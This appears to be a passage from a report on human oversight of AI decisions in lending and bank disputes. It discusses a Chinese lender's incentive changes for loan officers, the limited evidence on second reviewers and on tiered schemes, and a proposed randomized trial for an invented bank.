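Rewarding quality has more mixed results. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to count the default rate of an officer's recent loans in performance reviews. Afterwards, the information that officers gathered themselves added more value, and personal ties and pressure to meet targets did less damage. But fatigue and distrust of the model did more damage. Chen and colleagues suggest the new policy may have unintentionally worsened both the fatigue and the distrust. The lender changed the policy for everyone at once, so other events that summer could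 have contributed to these changes.

The bonuses led people to avoid explanations, which also suggests that reviewers paid for one result may neglect everything else. For example, a disputes clerk who earned a bonus only for catching planted errors could collect it by rejecting every refund, so the bank would need to reward her for approving valid refunds as well.

There is little direct evidence about second reviewers of AI decisions in finance. Research on hospital double checks found that independence is rare in practice. The German study offers a small hint about pooling opinions. For the loans they showed to customers, Yang and colleagues used the recommendation that bankers gave most often. It was right for seven of the ten loans, as many as the AI's. People who see the same seven facts about a borrower may miss the same things. If so, a second reviewer helps most when she has a different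 source of information.

### Tiered and untiered schemes

No published study has compared a tiered scheme with an untiered one in a working financial firm. Yan compared similar schemes, but with members of the public and a simulated agent. Costello and colleagues randomised how freely lenders could overrule a machine, which is one part of a tier. They did not vary which cases reached a person or what that person could see.

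At the Chinese lender, officers made all decisions until 2020, the model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and the two have shared them since. Comparing these periods would be misleading because the borrowers and interest rates changed along with the approval process. The lender brought officers back when regulators capped its rates and it began to seek new kinds of customers.

The invented bank could run a three-month trial that randomly assigns each dispute either to the tiers or to a process in which a clerk approves every refund. It would compare the money lost, the number of honest customers refused and the hours worked. Specialists would have to judge a sample of cases from both groups, because otherwise the bank would count only the mistakes that someone happened to notice. They would have to do this without knowing which process had handled each case.
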